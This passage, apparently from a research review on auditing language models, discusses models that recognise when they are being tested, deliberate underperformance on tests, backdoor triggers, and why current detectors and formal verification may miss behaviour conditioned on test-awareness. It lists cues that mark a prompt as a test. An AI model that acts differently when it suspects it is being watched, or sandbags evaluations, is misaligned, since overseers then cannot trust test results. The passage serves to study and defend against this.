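A model may behave differently under a condition that nobody planted, such as signs that it is being tested. Haselhorst and colleagues list deliberate underperformance on tests, along with backdoors, among the hidden behaviours an auditor should look for. Recent models sometimes write that they may be undergoing a test.

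A model that can recognise a test has the information that a defection trigger would need, though it may not behave differently because of it. This ability also weakens the evidence from good behaviour in tests. If a model behaves well on all of 10,000 random prompts, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence that it misbehaves on at most about 0.03% of prompts from the same source. That conclusion extends to real use only if the model treats test prompts and real ones alike.

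Most of the detectors above would be hard to apply to this condition. Nobody trained the model on examples that link a trigger phrase to a response, so Microsoft's scanner may have nothing to recover. Kumar's method needs a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, but ordinary training may have produced the behaviour gradually. Activation-matched finetuning does not depend on how a behaviour arose, and it worked on the model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests. However, researchers had planted that behaviour, and multiple-choice questions have an obvious format, which an auditor can include in the test prompts.

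A formal proof would not depend on whether the model detects that it is being tested, because a verifier analyses the weights and covers every prompt in the domain. But the domain would have to include the prompts that the model classifies as real use, and the signs of a test can be spread over a whole conversation. These signs might include an artificial-sounding company name, an unusually convenient opportunity to cheat or the absence of typing errors, and no fixed set of tokens captures them all.
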